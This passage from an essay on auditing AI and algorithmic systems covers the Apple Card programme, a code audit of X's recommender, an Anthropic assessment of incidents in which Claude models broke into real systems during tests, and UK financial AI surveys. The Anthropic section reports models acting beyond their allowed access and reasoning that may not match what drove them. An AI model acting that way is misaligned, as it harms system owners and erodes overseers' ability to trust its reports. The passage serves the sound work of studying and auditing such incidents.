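In 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs also began inviting some refused applicants to a programme that gave them steps to follow, such as paying off card debt, and approved those who completed it. This resembles Wachter and colleagues' idea that a counterfactual should work as a promise. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had got the card.

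The department imposed no penalty for discrimination. The CFPB, the federal consumer regulator, later fined Goldman Sachs $45 million and Apple $25 million over the card, but for other failings, such as misleading customers about interest-free instalments.

### The missing parts of X's recommender

X, formerly Twitter, has published about 615,000 lines of the code that chooses posts for its users. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far an outsider could trace a recommendation through the 2025 version. Few audits examine source code directly. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one did.

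One examination of X's released code started with the code that assembles a user's feed and traced each signal back to its source. It excluded code that the current feed doesn't use, and recorded a dead end wherever code in use depended on something X had not released. It then sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
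| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The 30 weights that combine predicted likes, replies and other reactions |
| Interface only | That another service supplies a signal, but not how | The ranking model |
| Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts |

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, including the parts that matter most for ranking. Suppose X considers showing someone a reply written by a stranger. An unreleased model predicts 15 kinds of reaction. The code weights these predictions and adds them up, but every weight is zero in the published version, so readers can't tell how much each reaction counts. The code then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the author is a stranger and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, but X may use other values in practice.

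All 30 weights count as one dead end, so the total of 13 doesn't measure how much is missing. Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references that looked like gaps but belonged to old code that the feed no longer uses. An auditor who didn't check for this could report rules that X had already dropped. In 2023, for example, the code multiplied the scores of users with a paid blue checkmark by up to four. That boost no longer applies, but the ranking model still receives the checkmark as an input, and its effect is unknown.

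X's use of its language model Grok to label posts makes tracing harder. When this labeling is switched on, the labels for spam, violence and other qualities feed into filters and ranking, but the release doesn't include Grok's instructions or define the labels. Even an auditor with a copy of Grok would need the stored original label, because a second run might produce a different one. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations. Nothing in the release contradicts that, but unreleased services could use the label.

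Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it published, so the most useful result may be the list of missing items. Researchers or regulators could request these under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its misleading paid checkmark and partly over researchers' access to data, but the decision did not concern ranking.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

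A developer may not find out why its own language-model agent acted as it did, even with the model, the training data and a record of every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

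The cases were hard to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of about 481 million found no others as serious. To explain the models' behaviour, the company relied mainly on four kinds of trace.

| Trace | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning and actions | Models don't write down everything that affects them |
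| Its answers when researchers stop the transcript and ask a question | The answers change with the wording |
| Tools that describe or score its internal activity | The descriptions can be false, and the scores cover only single words |
| Reruns from an edited transcript | The edits may be unrealistic, and earlier misbehaviour stays in the transcript |

Based on the models' written reasoning, Anthropic said in July that they appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it said this claim had been too strong. One reason to doubt it is that, in reruns of one point in its transcript, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged only about 11% of the time that its target might be real. Stronger evidence that the target was real raised this to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement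 that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped that line of attack.

Anthropic still couldn't establish what the model had believed. Its internal tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The company also searched its training data and earlier models for the source of the biased reasoning, but found no single root cause.

Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That seems a weak reason after the July mistake. Reruns are also flawed, but they test what changes the model's actions, while the other two methods are only reliable if the model's stated reasons are accurate.

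Anthropic was investigating itself, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff so that METR can conduct its own inquiry. METR can question the company and judge its conduct. Any penalty would probably have to come from a regulator or a court.

### How typical these cases are

Failures attract more investigation than successes because journalists and regulators have little reason to examine a model that works well. Public complaints led to the Apple Card inquiry and the Uber fine, and Anthropic's assessment began with break-ins. Access also affects which systems get examined. Amsterdam and X chose to open theirs, but organisations with something to hide can often refuse. Amsterdam's failure is visible partly because the city tested for bias, and without tests it would have had no bad results to disclose. These cases therefore can't show how often deployed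 models fail, or whether readable ones fail less often than opaque ones.

Surveys cover more organisations in less depth. Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey that the bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that 86% of firms use AI. The figure was 75% in the previous edition, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that more than half of the systems that matter most now use AI from outside suppliers. This makes it more likely that a supplier holds some of the records a firm would need to explain a decision.

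In the 2024 survey of 118 firms, nearly half of those using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. These self-ratings are weak evidence of what the firms could explain, because a careless bank might claim full understanding of a score it had bought, while a careful one might choose "partial" for a deep network it had tested thoroughly. Asking each firm to replay and explain ten past decisions would provide better evidence.

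A regulator could get more representative evidence by choosing systems at random from a public register, such as the Dutch one that lists Smart Check. It could ask each organisation for replays, run Rotterdam's two-copy test on the model, and compare the model's errors with those of the staff it replaced. If it examined 50 systems and none had a particular fault, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the systems on the register had it. These findings would not cover unregistered systems.
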